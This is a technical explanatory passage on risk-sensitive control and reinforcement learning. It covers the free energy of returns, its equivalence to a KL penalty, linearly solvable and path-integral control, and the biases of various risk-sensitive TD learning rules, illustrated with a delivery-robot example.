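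Mortensen and Talebi defend nested risk as safer because it discourages entering very dangerous states at every step, while a policy with an acceptable risk over the whole run may still pass through them. They acknowledge that nested risk can be too conservative for some applications. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, object to nested measures in general as hard to interpret, because their value depends on the order in which rewards arrive.

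In the *RASR* experiments, Hau and colleagues compared their planner, which varies β over time, with one that kept β constant, on three small benchmark problems with uncertain transition probabilities. They scored the policies by the EVaR of the discounted return, a static measure built from free energies. Both planners scored 50 on a river-swimming problem, and they were close on an inventory problem, at 294 and 290. On a population problem, the time-dependent planner scored −7,020 and the constant one −8,291. The comparison favours the time-dependent planner because it was designed to maximise this score, but the results still show that a planner with a constant β can do noticeably worse by the static measure.

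### Total reward without discounting

The other solution is to stop discounting. The total reward then stays meaningful only if runs end, so Su and colleagues study transient problems, in which every stationary policy reaches a final state in a finite expected number of steps. They prove that if the best achievable free energy is finite, some deterministic stationary policy attains it. Earlier results required all rewards to have the same sign, but theirs allows both positive and negative rewards, as with a robot that earns points for deliveries and loses them in crashes.

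A discount factor is equivalent to a chance of stopping only if the controller is risk-neutral. Su and colleagues show this with an example that has one state, one action and a reward of −0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is always −2, so its free energy is −2 for every β. With a 10% chance of stopping after each step instead, the mean total reward is also −2, but the total varies with the number of steps, and its free energy at β = −0.5 is −6.06.

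The same example shows the main danger of the approach, which is that the free energy can be −∞ even though the run is certain to end. Each further step occurs with probability 0.9 and multiplies exp(βX) by exp(0.2|β|). The average of exp(βX) is therefore finite only if 0.9 × exp(0.2|β|) is less than 1, so |β| must be below about 0.53. This problem cannot occur in discounted problems with bounded rewards.

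When the value is finite, the planner can apply the equation for Z repeatedly until Z converges, or solve a linear programme. Su and colleagues also adapt policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. This method must start from a policy with a finite value, and they have no practical way to find one.

They demonstrate the linear programme on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops at a capital of 7. The best policy is a list of bets, one for each amount of capital, so a person can check it. With a very cautious risk setting, the gambler always quits at once. With a slightly bolder one, the gambler bets 1 whenever the capital is above 1, and otherwise quits to avoid losing everything.

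For a task with a natural end, such as a delivery, total reward seems the best choice because the policy is stationary and the objective still covers the whole return. However, the designer has to check that β is not so negative that the value becomes infinite. A thermostat that runs for years has no final state, so its designer still has to choose between nested risk and caution that fades over time.

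## Why is risk sensitivity equivalent to a KL penalty?

The free energy can also be defined without an exponential. Suppose someone can change the probabilities of the outcomes but incurs a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for departing from the original ones. The free energy is the expected return under the changed probabilities, adjusted for the penalty. This person is an opponent who wants the return to be low when β is negative, and an ally who wants it to be high when β is positive.

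### The variational identity

Let P be the distribution of a return X, and let Q be any other distribution over the same outcomes. The tilted distribution P* multiplies the probability of each outcome x by exp(βx) and then rescales so that the total is 1:

P*(x) = P(x) exp(βx) / E[exp(βX)]

By the definition of the free energy F, the denominator equals exp(βF). The logarithm of P*(x) is therefore log P(x) + βx − βF, and putting this into the KL divergence between Q and P* gives

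KL(Q‖P*) = KL(Q‖P) − β E_Q[X] + βF

where E_Q is the average under Q. Solving for F gives

F = E_Q[X] − (1/β) KL(Q‖P) + (1/β) KL(Q‖P*)

This equation is true for every Q with a finite mean and a finite divergence from P, although F itself does not depend on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If β is negative, the last term is therefore zero or less, so the first two terms together are never below F, and they equal F only when Q is P*. If β is positive, the inequality is reversed. The result is the variational identity:

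F(X; β) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| } for negative β

F(X; β) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − KL(Q‖P)/β } for positive β

In both cases the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the positive case in much the same way and notes that the argument needs no calculus, only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. It also lists the fields that found the tilted optimum independently, including statistical physics, control theory and, most recently, language model fine-tuning.

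For a Gaussian return, the identity explains the factor of one half in the free energy μ + (β/2)σ². When β is negative, the opponent's tilt lowers the mean by |β|σ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence for that shift is β²σ²/2, and dividing it by |β| gives a penalty of |β|σ²/2, which offsets half of the reduction in the mean.

### An opponent who changes the odds

On the delivery robot's short route, a success has return 10 and probability 0.95, and a crash has return −20 and probability 0.05. At β = −0.1, the tilt multiplies the weight of a success by e⁻¹ and the weight of a crash by e². This multiplies the odds of a crash by e³, or about 20, and raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.51.

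The table shows what the opponent would achieve with this probability and with some others:

| Crash probability under Q | Expected return | Charge, KL(Q‖P)/0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the true value) | 8.50 | 0 | 8.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.51 (tilted) | −5.42 | 8.72 | 3.30 |
| 0.75 | −12.50 | 16.97 | 4.47 |
| 1 | −20.00 | 29.96 | 9.96 |

The lowest total is 3.30, the free energy found earlier from the exponential formula. The opponent does not make the crash certain, because the KL penalty would exceed the reduction in expected return. It cannot change the return on the safe route, because 8 is the only possible return there and any distribution that included another outcome would have an infinite KL divergence. For the same reason, if the designer left a crash out of the model, so that P gives it zero probability, the opponent cannot introduce it, and no value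 of β will make the robot take it into account.

The robot plans as if the probability of a crash were 0.51, about ten times the true figure of 0.05, even when there is little doubt about the true figure. The tilted probability is therefore not an estimate of the danger. At β = −0.02, about where the robot becomes indifferent between the two routes, the tilted probability is only 0.09.

A fixed β sets the price of changing the odds and leaves the opponent free to choose the amount. If all the returns double, the opponent raises the crash probability to 0.96, and the KL divergence grows from 0.87 to 2.68. A designer might prefer to fix the amount, by letting the opponent use any distribution within a given KL divergence of the model. In that case doubling the returns would not affect the opponent's choice. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization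 in Optimal Control*, describe the relationship between the two: with a fixed budget, the planner has to solve for the price that makes the opponent spend exactly that much, whereas in risk-sensitive control the designer sets the price in advance. (What either version guarantees when the model is wrong is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

*InFlow* (2026), which describes a planner for seasonal energy storage, reports that the opponent's tilt is largest where the possible next states differ most in value, which is where the opponent has most to gain. In that problem, this happens just before and during the dry season, when the transition model is also least reliable, so the extra caution comes at the right time. This is a fortunate feature of the problem, because the tilt depends on the values and the modelled probabilities, not on how reliable the model is. It would be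 just as large if the same probabilities came from a century of good data.

### A KL charge on the controller's own actions

Many control methods use a KL penalty for a different purpose, which is to keep the policy close to a reference policy ρ. Bhole and colleagues give expert demonstrations and a controller that already stabilises the system as possible references. Let W(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and let η be a positive number that sets how cheaply the policy π can depart from ρ. The best value the controller can get in state s is then

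V(s) = max over π of { E_π[W(s, a)] − (1/η) KL(π‖ρ) }

By the variational identity this equals

V(s) = (1/η) log E_ρ[exp(ηW(s, a))]

and the optimal policy is the reference policy tilted towards good actions, with π(a|s) proportional to ρ(a|s) exp(ηW(s, a)). Researchers often call this soft control, because the policy prefers better actions without always taking the best one.

Suppose the robot's reference policy at the depot is to choose between the short and safe routes by tossing a fair coin, and the robot values the routes at their means of 8.5 and 8. With η = 1, it takes the short route 62% of the time, and V is 8.28. This is between the 8.25 it would get by following the reference policy and the 8.5 it would get with no penalty. As η goes to zero, the robot's policy approaches the reference policy, and as η goes to infinity, the penalty disappears and the robot always takes the short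 route.

V is a free energy with a positive parameter, which is the formula for risk-seeking. The optimism is justified here because the values vary with the robot's own choice of action, and the robot can make the better action more likely, whereas it has no such control over the weather or a rotten bridge. A KL penalty on the policy therefore gives a value above the average over reference actions, while a KL penalty on an opponent who controls the transitions gives a value below the average over next states.

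Readers of the literature can easily miss this difference. *The BAR-SOT Method* (2026), a paper on control with a long-run average cost, correctly links its KL penalty on the control to risk-sensitive control, with the temperature (the weight on the penalty) as the risk parameter. But because the penalty falls on the controller, the risk parameter has the risk-seeking sign, and a reader who takes "risk-sensitive" to mean "cautious" would draw the wrong conclusion.

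There are at least two reasons to penalise a controller for departing from a reference. One, given by Gottwald and Braun (2020) in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, is that thinking uses resources. A decision-maker starts with a habit, ρ, and has to process information to improve on it. Gottwald and Braun use the KL divergence to measure the resources this takes. They note that the measure has to be a KL divergence if the total must be the same whether the decision-maker deliberates in one step or several.

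The other reason is computational. Bhole and colleagues show that a planner can solve the penalised problem, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. No round makes the original, unpenalised objective worse. In the depot example with η = 1, each round multiplies the odds of taking the short route by e^0.5, so the probability rises from 50% to 62%, then to 73%, and is above 99% after ten rounds. The penalty limits how much the solution changes in each round but has almost no effect on the final solution.

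### One equation with two parameters

A planner can use both penalties at once. With a policy parameter η and a risk parameter β, the Bellman equation becomes a pair of free energies:

V(s) = (1/η) log E_ρ[exp(ηW(s, a))]

W(s, a) = r + γ(1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

The first average is over the reference policy's actions and the second is over next states. This is the form in which Rosas and colleagues write it. They observe that the ordinary Bellman equation is already of this type, since taking the maximum over actions is a free energy with an infinite parameter, and taking the mean over next states is one with a parameter of zero. The familiar kinds of control problem differ only in the two settings:

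| Control problem | η | β | How it treats next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ∞ | 0 | Averages over them |
| Risk-averse | ∞ | Negative | Gives bad ones extra weight |
| Worst-case robust | ∞ | −∞ | Assumes the worst possible one |
| Risk-seeking | ∞ | Positive | Gives good ones extra weight |
| Soft, or KL-regularised | Finite | 0 | Averages over them |
| Soft and risk-averse | Finite | Negative | Gives bad ones extra weight |
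| Linearly solvable | Finite | Equal to η | Gives good ones extra weight |

In the worst-case row, the opponent can choose any next state to which the model gives a nonzero probability. Robust control more often restricts the opponent to a smaller set of transition probabilities, so the planner must replace the KL penalty with a hard limit. Rosas and colleagues include such problems in their framework by setting the penalty to zero inside the set and infinity outside it.

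When both parameters are finite, the robot at the depot combines the two attitudes. At β = −0.1, it values the short route at 3.30 and the safe one at 8. With η = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each route half the time, it takes the short route with probability below 1%, compared with 62% when β is zero. The probability stays above zero because the reference policy sometimes takes the short route.

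By 2013 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, among others, had combined a KL penalty on the policy with one on the transitions. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues extended the approach to a controller that is unsure of the transition probabilities in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016). They write α for η and put the discount factor inside the exponential, which changes the values slightly unless γ is 1. They prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to a unique solution from any starting point. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, 66 iterations starting from zero are enough to bring every value within 0.01 of the solution.

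Grau-Moya and colleagues apply the KL penalty to the controller's beliefs about the transition probabilities, so those beliefs are what the opponent can change. In Bhole's and Rosas's equations, the penalty is on the next state itself, so β applies to ordinary chance. Grau-Moya's planner first averages over chance for each candidate model, then takes a free energy over the candidates. If the robot knows that crashes happen at random on 5% of trips, there is only one candidate model, and the short route is worth 8.5 for every β. If the 5% is instead the probability that the bridge is rotten, there are two candidates, worth 10 and −20, and the route is worth 3.30 at β = −0.1.

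This distinguishes chance from ignorance about the model, something the free energy of the return cannot do on a single trip. It also lets caution fade as the robot gathers data, because the robot's beliefs settle on one model and β then has no effect.

But the recursion treats the unknown as if it were redrawn independently at every step. If the robot must commit in advance to twenty trips, with no discounting, the recursion would value the uncertain bridge at 66, the same as if crashes were independent, whereas the free energy of the total return is −370. The method is therefore much less cautious than it looks when one unknown fact affects many steps.

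Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrated their planner on a grid where the goal gives a reward of 1, holes give a reward of -1, and some tiles push the agent in an unknown direction. Under the reference policy, the agent chose at random among the available moves.

- With β = −400, the agent avoided the unknown tiles, and with β = 400 it planned a route through them on the assumption that they would push it the right way.
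- With η = 3, the agent's own behaviour was so random that narrow corridors between holes were dangerous, so it took wide ones. With η = 11 it was precise enough to take the narrow, shorter corridors.

A penalty that keeps the policy close to a random reference makes the agent's own behaviour a source of risk, which the planner has to allow for. When the agent learned as it went, optimism about the unknown tiles led it to explore them. This did not reduce its performance once it had enough data, although a very optimistic agent could persist with a bad plan early on. Lowering η also made the agent explore, but its performance stayed lower.

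### When the equation becomes linear

The last row of the table, where β equals η, has attracted the most interest because it is by far the easiest to solve. Without discounting, let z(s) = exp(ηV(s)). The two free energies then merge into one average:

z(s) = E[exp(ηr) z(s′)]

The average is over both the reference policy's actions and the transitions. The risk-sensitive Bellman equation in the previous section had a similar form but included a minimum over actions. This equation has no minimum, so it is linear in z, and a planner can solve it as a set of simultaneous equations. The planner can also estimate z(s) by running the reference policy many times from s and averaging exp(ηG), where G is the return. Finally, it can reuse solutions. If the robot may finish at any of several doors, Bhole and colleagues show that the planner can solve the problem for each door separately, add up the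 z values, and obtain the optimal policy as a weighted mixture of the separate policies.

Emanuel Todorov introduced this type of problem in 2006. In his version, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, rather than through separate actions. It is penalised by the KL divergence of those probabilities from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system would behave if left alone. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) explains that the passive dynamics in Todorov's method give zero probability to physically impossible transitions, so the controller cannot choose them. For a task that never ends, finding the optimal average cost becomes an eigenvalue problem.

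Todorov's controller is risk-neutral, even though its value has the risk-seeking form. The controller can actually produce the tilted distribution, so its value is the best expected result after subtracting the control cost. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) therefore treats the problem as the risk-neutral member of a larger family.

Path-integral control is the continuous counterpart. Kappen developed it for systems with Gaussian noise in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005). In one dimension, the state moves by (b + u)dt plus noise of variance ν dt, where b is the natural drift and u is the control, and the control cost is ½Ru² per unit of time. Over a short interval, the control shifts the mean of a Gaussian by u dt, so the KL divergence of the controlled motion from the uncontrolled motion is (u dt)²/(2ν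 dt), or u²dt/(2ν). The quadratic cost therefore equals λ times this KL divergence, where λ = Rν, and 1/λ corresponds to η.

With several dimensions, the noise and the control cost must match in every direction. The control cost must be high where there is little noise, and noise cannot enter where the controller has no influence. A vehicle that has precise steering with a low control cost and is exposed to unpredictable side winds would not meet this condition.

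When the condition holds, a controller can find its next move by simulating the uncontrolled system many times, weighting each run by exp(−cost/λ), and averaging the first random push of each run with those weights. But most random runs are useless. Kappen tested the method on a particle that has to pass through one of two gaps in a wall. With 100,000 plain random runs, the estimated cost was wrong by as much as 6 at some starting points. Steering the samples towards the gaps and correcting the weights to compensate reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with only 100 runs.

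*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the idea's later history from robot learning to model predictive path integral control, which repeats the calculation as the system moves.

In most control problems, though, the controller chooses actions and the environment determines the rest. Bhole and colleagues show that the linear equation then requires the policy penalty and the transition penalty to have equal weights. The policy's weight is positive, so the transitions' weight must be too, which makes the controller risk-seeking about events it cannot influence.

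In the depot example, with η and β both equal to 1, the free energy of the short route is 9.95. The robot acts as if it could rule out a crash altogether for a KL penalty of −log 0.95, or about 0.05. It takes the short route 88% of the time, compared with 62% for a soft controller that averages over crashes correctly.

Bhole and colleagues also explain the result in terms of inference. Some methods build a controller by assuming that a run with a higher return is more likely to count as a success, then inferring which actions the controller probably took given that the run succeeded. This yields exactly the linear case. The inference doesn't account for how much of the success was due to luck. Repeating the procedure with each solution as the new reference removes only the penalty on the policy, so the iteration converges to risk-seeking control that is still optimistic about the environment.

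The fault disappears in a deterministic environment because each action has only one possible next state, leaving no randomness to be optimistic about. A method based on the linear equation can therefore perform well on a nearly deterministic simulator but take bad gambles on a system with substantial noise.

Dvijotham and Todorov combined the linear equation with risk aversion. They let an opponent alter the controller's chosen transition probabilities, and they replaced the controller's KL penalty with a related measure, the Rényi divergence. The two measures agree for Gaussian distributions with equal covariance. When the control penalty has a weight of 1, the controller tilts the passive dynamics towards good states with strength 1, and the opponent tilts them back with strength |β|. At β = −1 the two tilts cancel, and the system follows its passive dynamics. If β is more negative, the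 opponent's tilt is stronger, and in the planner's model the system drifts towards worse states.

### Other quantities called free energy

In physics, the Helmholtz free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work at a constant temperature. It equals the energy minus the temperature times the entropy. Gottwald and Braun distinguish two ideas in the study of intelligent behaviour that are also called free energy because their formulas look similar to this one. This section uses the first, which is a trade-off between utility and a KL penalty. The second is the variational free energy, which measures how far an approximate belief is from the correct one.

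Suppose the robot believes that the bridge is rotten with probability 0.05, and then hears it creak. Rotten bridges creak 80% of the time and sound ones 20%. By Bayes' rule the probability of rot rises to 0.04/0.23, or about 0.17. In larger problems this calculation is often too hard to do exactly, so a program tries out approximate beliefs q and chooses the one with the lowest variational free energy:

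E_q[−log p(creak | bridge)] + KL(q‖prior)

The minimum is −log 0.23, or 1.47, and only the exact answer of 0.17 reaches it. Keeping the old belief of 0.05 gives 1.54.

Bayes' rule is an instance of the same variational identity, with the log-likelihood of the evidence in place of the return and β = 1, so that the evidence tilts the prior. After hearing a creak, the robot should believe the updated probability, because a creak is evidence that the bridge is rotten. The size of the loss in a crash is not evidence about the state of the bridge, so a risk-averse robot that tilts its probabilities by the return is applying a planning rule rather than learning from evidence.

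Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, uses the variational free energy for perception and adds a third quantity, the expected free energy, for choosing actions. In Rosas and colleagues' account, the theory represents preferences as probabilities, so an agent treats the outcomes it wants as the ones it expects. A plan's expected free energy falls as its outcomes become more desirable and as its observations reveal more about hidden facts. An active-inference robot would therefore see some value in inspecting the bridge just because the inspection reduces uncertainty. A controller that maximises the free energy of its return would inspect the bridge only if the result could improve its later decisions by more than the inspection cost.

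## How can free energy be learned from single samples?

The planners in the previous sections use known transition probabilities. A controller without them must learn from experience. TD(0) learns the mean return this way, storing one number per state and making a small correction after every step. The same method fails for the free energy because of the logarithm in its definition. Researchers have found several alternatives, but some converge to a different quantity, which can be very far from the free energy when disasters are rare.

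### The logarithm of a sample average

TD(0) works because its sampled target, r + γV(s′), is correct on average, so the errors of individual samples cancel over many small updates. In the risk-sensitive Bellman equation, the average is inside a logarithm:

V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))]

If a learner replaces the average inside the logarithm with a single sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves r + V(s′). This is the ordinary TD(0) target without discounting, so the learner is risk-neutral whatever the value of β.

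Averaging several samples before taking the logarithm helps, but some bias remains. Suppose the delivery robot makes n trips on the short route, which returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. It then averages exp(βX) over those trips at β = −0.1 and converts the result to a free energy. The true value is 3.30, but the estimate has these averages over many repetitions:

| Trips per estimate | Average estimate |
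|---|---|
| 1 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 5.24 |
| 100 | 3.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 |

The logarithm is concave, so random fluctuations in the sample average lower the mean of its logarithm. After dividing by β, the estimate is too high on average when β is negative and too low when β is positive, so the bias is always towards the risk-neutral value. In ten trips, the robot has a 60% chance of seeing no crash, in which case its estimate is 10, above even the mean return of 8.5.

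### Learning Z first

The exponential value function, Z = exp(βV), avoids the problem because its Bellman equation is an ordinary expectation. A single transition gives an unbiased target:

Z(s) ← Z(s) + α[exp(βr) Z(s′) − Z(s)]

The learner takes the logarithm only when computing V. On the short route the true Z is 0.719. A success has a target of 0.368 and a crash has a target of 7.389, so their errors relative to the true Z are −0.351 and +6.67, and the errors from nineteen successes cancel the error from one crash. If the learner sets the step size to 1/n on the nth trip, Z is exactly the sample average, and V has the bias shown in the table. This bias disappears as data accumulate, unlike the bias from taking the logarithm of a single sample.

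To find a good policy, the learner can keep a table of Z with one entry for each action in each state, as in Q-learning. Vivek Borkar published an algorithm of this type in 2002 for tasks that never end, where the objective is the free energy per step. Z would grow or shrink without limit in these tasks, so the algorithm divides every target by the current entry for one fixed state and action. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, by Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), notes that most research on learning with exponential utility has dealt with this long-run average setting. For problems with too many states to list, *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* replaces the table with a weighted sum of features and proves that learning converges.

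Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) study tasks of fixed length in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They average exp(β(r + V(s′))) over all past visits to a state and action, then take the logarithm. To encourage exploration, their algorithm adjusts each average so that rarely tried actions look better. When β is negative, it subtracts a bonus, because a smaller average means a higher value. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, and the average loss per run compared with the best policy goes to zero.

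Working with Z also improves the guarantees. Earlier analyses tracked the errors in V and obtained a bound with a factor of exp(|β|H²), where H is the number of steps and each reward is between 0 and 1. Fei and colleagues tracked the errors in Z instead, which reduced the factor to about exp(|β|H). With |β| = 0.1 and H = 20, the factor falls from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to about 7.

Discounting requires a further change. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, store Z(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)/γ), where Q(s, a) is the nested value of taking action a in state s. The update is

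Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + α[exp(βr/γ) (min over a′ of Z(s′, a′))^γ − Z(s, a)]

The expectation is again outermost, so one sample is enough. A second algorithm updates Q itself and keeps a separate running average of the exponential. That average adapts much faster than Q, so its logarithm is nearly correct when it is used to update Q. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability one, and Naskar and colleagues add that the error after n updates shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

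Both converge to the optimum for nested risk. Thoppe and colleagues state that the result is also optimal for the exponential utility of the whole discounted return, but in a follow-up paper Naskar and colleagues, largely the same group, say that the two objectives can rank policies differently. In tasks that always end and have no negative rewards, the optimal values of the two objectives differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ.

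Naskar and colleagues tested the algorithms on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and falling off a cliff gives −30. The shortest path runs along the cliff edge, and the agent has a 2% chance of slipping at each step. Ordinary Q-learning chose that path, and so did the one-table algorithm at β = −0.0001. At β = −10, both algorithms chose paths farther from the cliff, and the one-table algorithm produced more consistent policies over ten repetitions.

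In that experiment, at β = −10 and γ = 0.9, a single fall multiplies the target for Z by exp(333), or about 10¹⁴⁵. A table of ordinary floating-point numbers can hold such a value, but entries that differ so much in size are awkward to learn, which is a reason to look for rules that update V directly.

### Weighting good and bad surprises

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, kept the TD update but changed the weight of each TD error δ according to its sign:

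V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 − κ)δ if δ is positive, and V(s) + α(1 + κ)δ if it is negative

The parameter κ is between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the learner respond more to bad surprises than to good ones, so its estimate settles below the mean. The update needs no exponential or logarithm. Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that their algorithms converge with probability one.

However, the estimate settles where (1 − κ) times the average positive error equals (1 + κ) times the average size of the negative errors, and this limit is not a free energy. With κ = 0.69, the limit is about 3.3 on the short route, close to the free energy at β = −0.1. On the third route, which has a one-in-a-thousand return of −1,490, the limit with the same κ is just under 2, while the free energy at the same β is −1,421.

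If all returns double, the TD errors double too, but their signs and weights stay the same, so the learned value also doubles. The free energy does not scale this way, so no fixed κ can match a fixed β when the scale of the returns changes. A designer who wants a measure that doesn't depend on the units of reward may prefer the κ rule, but its value function lacks the mathematical guarantees of the free energy.

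### Applying a utility function to the TD error

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea by passing the whole TD error through an increasing function u:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[u(δ) − x₀]

Here x₀ is a constant that the designer chooses. For a random target X, the estimate settles at the value v for which E[u(X − v)] = x₀. If u is a straight line through the origin and x₀ is zero, v is the mean. If u consists of two straight pieces with different slopes that meet at zero, the method gives the rule of Mihatsch and Neuneier. Shen and colleagues wanted to model people, who often treat gains and losses differently. In an investment game with 30 players, their method fitted the players' choices much better than ordinary Q-learning did.

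One choice of u gives exactly the free energy. Take u(δ) = (exp(βδ) − 1)/β and x₀ = 0:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[exp(βδ) − 1]/β

The estimate v stops moving when the average of exp(β(X − v)) is 1. At that point exp(βv) equals the average of exp(βX), so v is the free energy. The learner never has to estimate a logarithm, because it compares each sample with its current estimate inside the exponential. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) derives the same update from a loss function used in audio processing.

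On the short route at β = −0.1, the updates balance when the value estimate is 3.30. A success then has a TD error of 6.70, which the formula shrinks to 4.88, and a crash has a TD error of −23.30, which it enlarges to −92.8, so nineteen successes cancel one crash. In a discounted task, the rule converges to a nested value with the discount inside the free energy, V(s) = F(r + γV(s′); β).

The general convergence proof requires the slope of u to stay between two positive numbers, and an exponential does not meet this condition. Shen and colleagues meet it by replacing u with straight lines outside a certain range. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, TD errors at the solution cannot exceed 2R/(1 − γ), so changing u beyond that point leaves the solution unchanged but prevents very large updates early in training. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the convergence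 proof to entropic value functions under weaker assumptions.

In practice, designers often keep the step size constant so that the learner can follow a changing environment. The estimates then keep fluctuating, which biases V in opposite directions for the two exact methods. For a single random return and a negative β, learning Z gives the right Z on average, but the resulting V is slightly too high on average. The exponential TD rule instead gives the right average of exp(−βV), which makes V slightly too low on average, the safer error for a cautious controller.

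### The sigmoid rule

Delétang and colleagues wanted a rule about as simple as TD(0) that still had a formal link to the free energy. They multiply the TD error by twice a sigmoid of itself:

V(s) ← V(s) + 2α S(βδ) δ, where S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid S rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. At β = 0 the weight 2S is always 1, which gives TD(0). When β is negative, the weight is between 0 and 1 for good surprises and between 1 and 2 for bad ones. Since 2S(βδ) equals 1 + tanh(βδ/2), this is Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule with a κ that grows with the size of the surprise. Delétang and colleagues arrived at it from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of animal learning in which a factor of 0 or 1 indicates whether a stimulus is present.

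Their main result is that for Gaussian targets the rule settles exactly at the free energy. The proof uses symmetry. Let the target have mean μ, variance σ² and density p, and let v be the current estimate. Now pair each outcome at a distance d above v with the outcome at the same distance below it. The upper outcome pushes the estimate up by an average amount proportional to p(v + d) S(βd) d, and the lower one pushes it down in proportion to p(v − d) S(−βd) d. To compare them, one needs two ratios:

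p(v + d)/p(v − d) = exp(−2d(v − μ)/σ²)

S(βd)/S(−βd) = exp(βd)

The upward push divided by the downward push is therefore

exp(d[β − 2(v − μ)/σ²])

If v equals the Gaussian free energy, μ + (β/2)σ², the bracket is zero and the pushes cancel at every distance. At every distance, the upward push is stronger if v is below this value, and the downward push is stronger if v is above it. The average update is therefore zero only at the free energy, and otherwise always points towards it.

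Delétang and colleagues checked this by running the rule ten times on 4,000 random samples for each of β = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Each run started from an estimate of 1.5 and used a step size of 0.02. On samples from a standard Gaussian, the estimates settled around the true free energies, more slowly when |β| was large. On samples from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, they settled at the wrong values for every β except zero, although the values still rose with β. At β = −4, for example, the true free energy is −1.31, but the average update is zero at −1.62.

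The symmetry argument describes the average update, so it does not by itself prove that a learner using random samples converges. Delétang and colleagues conjectured that for Gaussian targets the average update, before multiplying by α, is at most twice the distance between v and the free energy, and expected a convergence proof to follow from this. It seems that no proof of the inequality has been published.

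For independent Gaussian samples, however, convergence can be proved without the conjecture. On average, each update points toward the free energy, and no sample can move the estimate by more than 2α times its distance from that sample. If the step sizes also shrink at the usual rate, the estimate converges to the free energy with probability one, by a standard theorem on stochastic approximation. A full reinforcement-learning problem is harder because the targets contain other estimates that are also changing.

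Delétang and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption may hold approximately because, by the central limit theorem, sums of many independent effects tend towards a Gaussian. This is plausible for the return of a long run with many small shocks. But the rule uses the one-step target, r + γV(s′), which can take only two values if a state has only two possible successors, however long the run is.

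Udovichenko and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulated trading problem with a known solution. When the trader's total profit was Gaussian, the loss function for the sigmoid rule was as accurate as the exact alternatives. Adding a quadratic payment at the end made the total non-Gaussian, and training with this loss function then produced the wrong value function.

### Rare disasters

The short route's returns are far from Gaussian. At β = −0.1 the sigmoid rule settles at about 6.87, whereas the true free energy is 3.30. At 6.87, a success has a TD error of 3.13 and a crash has one of −26.87. The weights are 0.85 and 1.87, so the weighted errors are 2.65 and −50.3, and nineteen successes cancel one crash. Given a choice between the short route and a certain return of 5, the robot would take the short route, even though the certain return has the higher free energy.

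The reason shows up when one expands the two updates for small errors:

Exponential rule: δ + (β/2)δ² + (β²/6)δ³ + …

Sigmoid rule: δ + (β/2)δ² − (β³/24)δ⁴ + …

The first two terms agree, so for β close to zero both rules account for the mean and variance of any distribution. The sigmoid rule lacks the cubic term, which responds to skewness. A Gaussian has no skewness, but a rare crash makes the return strongly skewed towards low values. More negative values of β produce other errors:

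| β | Free energy of the short route | Where the sigmoid rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 8.27 | 8.29 |
| −0.1 | 3.30 | 6.87 |
| −0.2 | −5.25 | 5.28 or −16.12 |
| −0.5 | −14.01 | −20.00 |

At β = −0.5 the rule undervalues the route, as if a crash were certain. At β = −0.2 it has two stable fixed points, neither near the free energy. With small steps, a learner that starts above about −3.8 will usually drift to 5.28, and one that starts below it to −16.12. Two robots with the same β on the same road can therefore learn values more than 20 points apart.

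This happens because a very good surprise moves the estimate less than a moderately good one. With a negative β, the update is largest when δ is about 1.28/|β| and shrinks towards zero as δ grows further, so once the estimate is very low, successes hardly raise it. Shen and colleagues' convergence theorem excludes such rules because it requires u to be increasing. Delétang and colleagues warn that learning can become very slow when most samples fall where the sigmoid is nearly zero. They suggest keeping the sigmoid above a small minimum, especially early in training.

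A larger disaster makes the rule's optimism worse. On the third route, at β = −0.1, the rule has a resting point at 6.34. That is only half a point lower than on the short route, although the free energy is lower by more than 1,400. The sigmoid can at most double the weight of a crash, while the exponential rule gives it a weight that grows without limit. (There is another resting point near −1,490, and a single crash can send the estimate towards it if the step size is large.)

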